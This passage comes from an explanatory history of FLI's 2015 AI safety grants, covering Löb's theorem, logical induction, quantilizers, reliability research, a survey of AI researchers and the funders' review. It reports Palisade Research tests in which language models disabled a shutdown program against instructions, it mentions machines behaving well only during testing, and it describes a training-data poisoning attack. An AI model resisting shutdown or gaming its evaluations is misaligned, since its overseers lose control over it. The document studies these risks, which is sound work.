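Successors raise a further problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a logical system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that also reasons in T. Ideally, the agent could prove that anything its successor proves safe is safe, without checking each proof in advance.

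Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if T is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. So the agent cannot use its own standards of proof to rule out that its successor's proofs are worthless.

Löb's theorem makes the obstacle more precise. Let S be the statement "opening this valve is safe". If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then S is true."

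1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it has proved L, and combining the two gives a proof of S.
2. By assumption, T accepts that S is true if T proves S. So T has shown that if it proves L, then S is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
4. T can now check that it has proved L, and S follows.

The argument holds whether or not the valve is safe, so an agent that could prove its successor trustworthy about every statement could prove every statement, true or false. An agent can safely trust a successor this completely if the successor uses a weaker logic, but the next generation would then need a still weaker one. A machine that improved itself many times would become less and less able to justify its actions.

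### Logical induction

The most important result FLI lists under the MIRI grant is "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in September 2016. The paper uses probability in place of proof. Standard probability theory deals badly with mathematics because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, the probability that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 must be 0 or 1. Someone with no time to calculate the digit would more sensibly say 10%.

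Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A separate process slowly proves and publishes theorems. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast, however foolish their strategies.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no trader can do this. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day the algorithm considers a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and finds prices at which all their trades together make almost no profit.

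Suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for "this digit is a 7" on digits of pi too distant for any trader to calculate in time. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 15 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. After 1,000 digits it would have made about $50, and it could limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. Its profit would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids, so the price has to approach 10 cents. If the digits had a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader would profit from it until the prices reflected it.

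The same argument gives the market a kind of self-trust. If its expected future probability for a statement is 80%, its current probability should be about 80%, or a trader could profit from the difference. For any chosen length, the market also comes to assign a probability near 100% to the claim that no proof shorter than that length derives a contradiction in its logic. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about itself but not the probabilities it can assign.

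The Future of Life Institute expected logical induction to help machines reason about their successors. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier doubted MIRI's research, cited a very positive outside review of the logical induction paper when it gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so it could assign absurd probabilities for longer than the age of the universe without violating them. It also produces beliefs and does not choose actions, so a machine might be able to rely completely on its future self's mathematics and still have no assurance that its future self would have the right goals.

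FLI lists five other papers under the same grant. One, by Jessica Taylor, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the top 10% or so by expected reward. If ordinary actions do an average of 1 unit of hidden harm, a random choice from the top 10% does at most 10 units on average. An agent that searches for the single best action has no such limit. Quantilizing is easier to apply than logical induction, but it fails if even one ordinary action in a million could be catastrophic enough to make the average harm large.

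### Proof or experience

Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650 for a project that rejected the search for proofs. He argued in his summary that the method "suffers from inherent paradoxes" and depended on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and he cited Löb's theorem among his objections. He also thought a machine would rarely find a useful change to itself that it could prove beneficial, because the search would take extraordinary foresight or an impossible amount of computing.

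He proposed that machines make many tiny, reversible changes and keep the ones that work. A warehouse robot might add a new rule for choosing its route but keep the old one, using the new rule occasionally at first and relying on it more as results came in. Researchers would also put the young system under pressure to see whether it kept to its constraints. In 2016 Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the approach in "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers". The idea was older than the grant, and the Future of Life Institute's list of results includes a 2013 report on it.

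Steunebrink's point about assumptions was sound, and the research priorities document had made it too. Testing examines a system in the real world, but only in the situations that come up. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which is too high for a machine that makes a million decisions a day. Some mistakes also can't be reversed, and a sufficiently capable machine might recognize the tests and behave well only during them.

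The two approaches are less opposed than they appear in the proposals. In June 2016, Steunebrink took part in two workshops in a 22-day series that MIRI ran with FHI. Engineers can use proofs for the parts of a system they understand and tests for the rest. For today's large neural networks, though, they have had to rely almost entirely on testing, because nobody can write a precise specification of good behavior or prove that such a network meets it.

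Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, received $36,750 to make the proof-based approach more concrete. Several partial solutions to the self-trust problem existed on paper, but software for checking proofs had little support for reasoning about itself. Kumar planned to implement a simple agent that used the partial solutions to decide whether to modify itself. In April 2016 he joined Fallenstein and six others at a MIRI workshop on the subject. The Future of Life Institute's publication list for that year has no paper under his grant.

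### Shutdown after 2016

MIRI later lost confidence that this research would be finished in time. It started a new research program in 2017 and kept most of the work private, and in 2020 its director, Nate Soares, reported that the program had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication first, because alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough. Later that year MIRI stopped supporting its team on the theory of agents. It now campaigns for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders say the field is nowhere near a theory that could make such a system safe, though they do not say that theorems such as those on logical induction were wrong.

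Researchers can now test whether AI models resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave language models easy math problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown program to finish the problems. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions not to interfere. In 2026 Palisade reported similar behavior from a language model that controlled a robot dog.

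In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation, that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. The models they examined stopped resisting when the prompt clearly said that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade also found that small changes in wording had large effects, but some of the models it tested still resisted when given clearer instructions.

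These results fit the old worry that a machine with a task will avoid being switched off, but they fit the mathematics less well. An ideal agent of the kind MIRI studied would resist whenever resistance helped it reach its goal, while these models resist or comply depending on the wording of a sentence. Orseau and Armstrong's fix would probably not help, because it stops an agent from learning to avoid interruptions it has experienced, and there is no evidence from the tests that the models resisted because people had interrupted them before.

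## What the round produced and changed

By the Future of Life Institute's count, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or attended 87 workshops by the end of 2016, a year and a half after the awards. The grants paid for 15 workshops and five university courses. The institute's *2017 Annual Report* adds 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops for the following year.

The grantees produced those 76 papers, but academics publish whether or not FLI funds them. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had five funders, each of which could have counted it in full. Counting only peer-reviewed papers would also leave out two of the round's best-known products, because "Logical Induction" was a working paper in 2016 and Bostrom's essay on openness was a technical report. Looking at what some of the papers did helps show whether the money paid for new safety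 research.

### New research and relabelled research

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $255,160 to study how AI systems could detect their own failures. Most machine learning programs rely on new data resembling the data they were trained on. If a sensor breaks or users change their habits, the program keeps making predictions without signaling a problem. As Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, the project aimed to train models that would work under a range of conditions and check their assumptions while running, so that they could fall back on something safe.

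In one of the project's papers, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) found a way to estimate how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data by measuring how often independent sources of evidence agree.

For example, suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Any two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 82% of the time, p must be either 0.9 or 0.1. An observer who knows that the programs do better than guessing can conclude that each is right 90% of the time, without seeing the correct answers. If the programs differ in accuracy, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to work out the accuracy of each program.

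Statisticians had worked out a version of this by 1979. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to scores that penalize a model for confident errors, and applied it to three parts of one model's input instead of three programs. They also used it to retrain a model on unlabelled data.

They tested the method on handwritten digits. Each image was made from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They distorted the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. With 10,000 unlabelled images, the method estimated the model's error accurately even when the distortion was severe. Retraining made the model worse when the distortion was slight but much better when it was heavy.

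The test favored the method because Steinhardt and Liang had built the images so that the three parts were independent. They called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their approach. In practice, sources of evidence often fail together. If fog obscures three cameras on a car in the same way, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the method will wrongly estimate that the error rate is low.

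Liang's group also looked for the training data behind a model's mistakes. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) measured the effect of a training example by calculating how the model would change if that example counted very slightly less. This avoids removing the example and training the model again, which takes far too long with thousands of examples. They used the same mathematics to attack a model that told dogs from fish. For each of 591 test images, they separately altered one of the model's 1,800 training images too subtly for a person to notice, and they flipped the model's answer on 335 of the test images.

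This work won the best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2017). Researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 in March 2017 to plan further research on reliability, and then a larger grant to carry it out.

Liang's papers are about reliability, as FLI had asked. Some others on FLI's list look more like ordinary AI research. For example, *Markovian State and Action Abstractions for MDPs via Hierarchical MCTS* (Bai, Srivastava and Russell, 2016) improved a method of planning by tree search. A program that plans this way simulates many sequences of actions before it acts. With ten choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps. Bai and colleagues reduced the work by grouping similar situations. A delivery robot, for instance, could plan from room to room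 before working out its path within each room. Grouping hides the robot's exact position, which still affects what happens next, so their program treats the position as something to infer.

In its note on the paper, FLI says the method lets agents look further ahead. That would help an agent with bad goals as much as one with good goals, and the abstract does not mention safety. Faster planning is somewhat relevant to Russell's project, part of which was about metareasoning, or how a machine should use its limited thinking time. But FLI had said it wanted research aimed explicitly at making AI more robust or beneficial, and this paper is a weak fit.

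After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Publications alone can't show how common this was, because a researcher who changed direction for the grant could write the same paper as one who only changed how they described their work. Liang's and Bai's papers suggest that FLI funded both kinds of researcher.

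### A small grant and a famous survey

One of the smallest grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this money and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. According to the summary hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the project would study how the brain's computing power compares with a supercomputer's and how often other technologies have advanced in sudden jumps.

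The project's best-known result was a survey of AI researchers that Grace and her co-authors, including Owain Evans, another grantee, ran in May and June 2016. They invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges support from FLI, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute. The analytics company Altmetric ranked it the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017 in any field, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2018).

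Collectively, the respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every job, and the combined answer was 122 years. A machine that could do every task could also do every job, so the two forecasts should have been close. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that their answers depended heavily on the wording.

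The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which can now be checked. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop clerk by about 2022, but that year SpeedFolding, a research robot that was fast for its time, still took up to two minutes per garment. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023.

Respondents were furthest off on mathematics. Their median forecast for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. Respondents expected AI to do publishable mathematical research by about 2059. In January 2026 AI systems solved an open problem posed by the mathematician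 Paul Erdős, number 728 on a public list of his problems. The milestone also required AI to choose which theorems to prove, which it did not do here, but the forecast already looks far too late for finding proofs.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. The 2016 forecasts are now a poor guide to the future, but they gave later researchers a baseline for measuring changes in expert opinion. That is a good return on about $50,000, even if FLI paid only part of the cost.

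Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI could be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only about 8% thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63% thought it was less valuable. These answers came a year after FLI's awards, but without answers to the same questions from before 2015, there is no way to tell whether the open letter and the grants had changed anyone's mind.

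### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy's main goal had been to help the field grow, and in its review it sorted many of the grants by how much they seemed likely to help.

| Grants | Open Philanthropy's opinion |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| 8 | Run by people or groups in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
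| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded |
| 2 | Training programs in reasoning, which it later funded separately |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in its opinions. It mostly avoided naming projects, to protect grantees' reputations, so outsiders cannot compare its opinions with the research. FLI's staff read the review before publication. The review is candid for a funder, but it is closer to informed impressions than to an independent evaluation.

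Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the roughly eight grants that its money had probably made possible. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Howie Lempel, who had handled the contribution, thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the large amount of time he had spent.

The review also found a practical flaw in how FLI paid for multi-year projects. Because of the way its funding worked, FLI used a series of one-year grants, which some grantees said made it harder to plan research, hire people and get their universities' approval.

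### Workshops and public agencies

The clearest example of the round's wider influence is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at ICML in June 2016. The grant supported the workshop, and FLI co-organized it. Participants discussed how to train models that withstand deliberate attacks, how to make reinforcement learning more cautious, and how to prove that a learned behavior meets a specification. They also recommended having a "red team" try to corrupt a system's data before anyone relied on the system. Kumar reported that Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and Liang was a grantee.

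The link to the National Science Foundation (NSF) is less direct. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director there, had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued that an NSF call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves should include language similar to FLI's. This is reasonable evidence that the letter had some influence, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had contributed.

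It also suspected that publicity around the round might have contributed to DARPA's program on "explainable" AI, which funded research on systems that can give reasons for their decisions. It had no specific information about a connection, and DARPA could easily have started the program for its own reasons, since soldiers and analysts need to know when to trust a machine. The program should therefore not count as a result of the grants.

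### The rest of Musk's money

In December 2017, FLI opened a second competition for part of the $4 million it had held back from the first. By then FLI considered near-term safety research better established, so the new round focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In this round, 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). FLI funded ten of them, awarding almost exactly $2 million. About one applicant in 18 won a grant, compared with about one in eight in 2015, but the median grant was larger, at about $222,000.

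The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's program on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, who planned a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model what would make competing AI developers keep safety agreements. Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans won grants in both rounds.

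Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirmed that the money for both rounds came from Musk's original $10 million pledge. Together the rounds account for at most about $8 million, and FLI's announcements of them don't explain the other $2 million or so.

### A much larger field

The 2015 round was small by today's standards but very large for its time. The combined budgets of groups working on AI safety were about $1.8 million in 2014 and $3.3 million in 2015, though some of the underlying figures are only rough estimates. FLI awarded about twice as much in one day as the whole field spent that year, although it paid the money out over about three years. In 2016 spending rose to about $6.5 million, about a third of it through FLI's grants.

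Later funders have given much more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. By February 2026 the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, and the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), more than five times the value of FLI's 2015 awards before adjusting for inflation. Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Because there are now several large funds, no single grant round is likely to matter as much to the field as FLI's did in 2015.

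### Critics of the donors

Some scholars object to the way a few wealthy donors shaped the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that a close-knit community with roots in effective altruism sustains the field through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prizes as well as research. They think outsiders need to understand this community's moral convictions to evaluate its claims about AI. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue that the same set of ideologies drives both the race to build AGI and the effort to make it safe, often with the same people's money. They think engineers should build systems with narrow purposes that they can test properly.

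Musk fits this description well, since he helped found OpenAI five months after FLI announced the grants. Some of FLI's applicants told Open Philanthropy's advisers that they were concerned about who sat on the review panel.

One reply is that the field is broader than its critics suggest. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers for *AI safety for everyone* and found a lot of research on practical problems with existing systems. The 2015 grants were also more varied than a donor trying to impose one theory of AI risk would have chosen. FLI paid Peter Asaro to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Heather Roff to study human control over autonomous weapons. It funded both MIRI's search for mathematical proofs and Bas Steunebrink's project, which rejected that approach.

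The projects were varied, but the field can still be criticized for depending on too few donors. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 round and later supported Russell's center, Bostrom's institute, MIRI and Liang. A researcher whose ideas it disliked had few other places to apply. Defenders can fairly reply that public agencies had funded almost no work on the subject, so the realistic alternative in 2015 was less research rather than more democratic funding. Governments have since begun to pay for more of it, although about a fifth of the money in the UK's Alignment Project comes from OpenAI.
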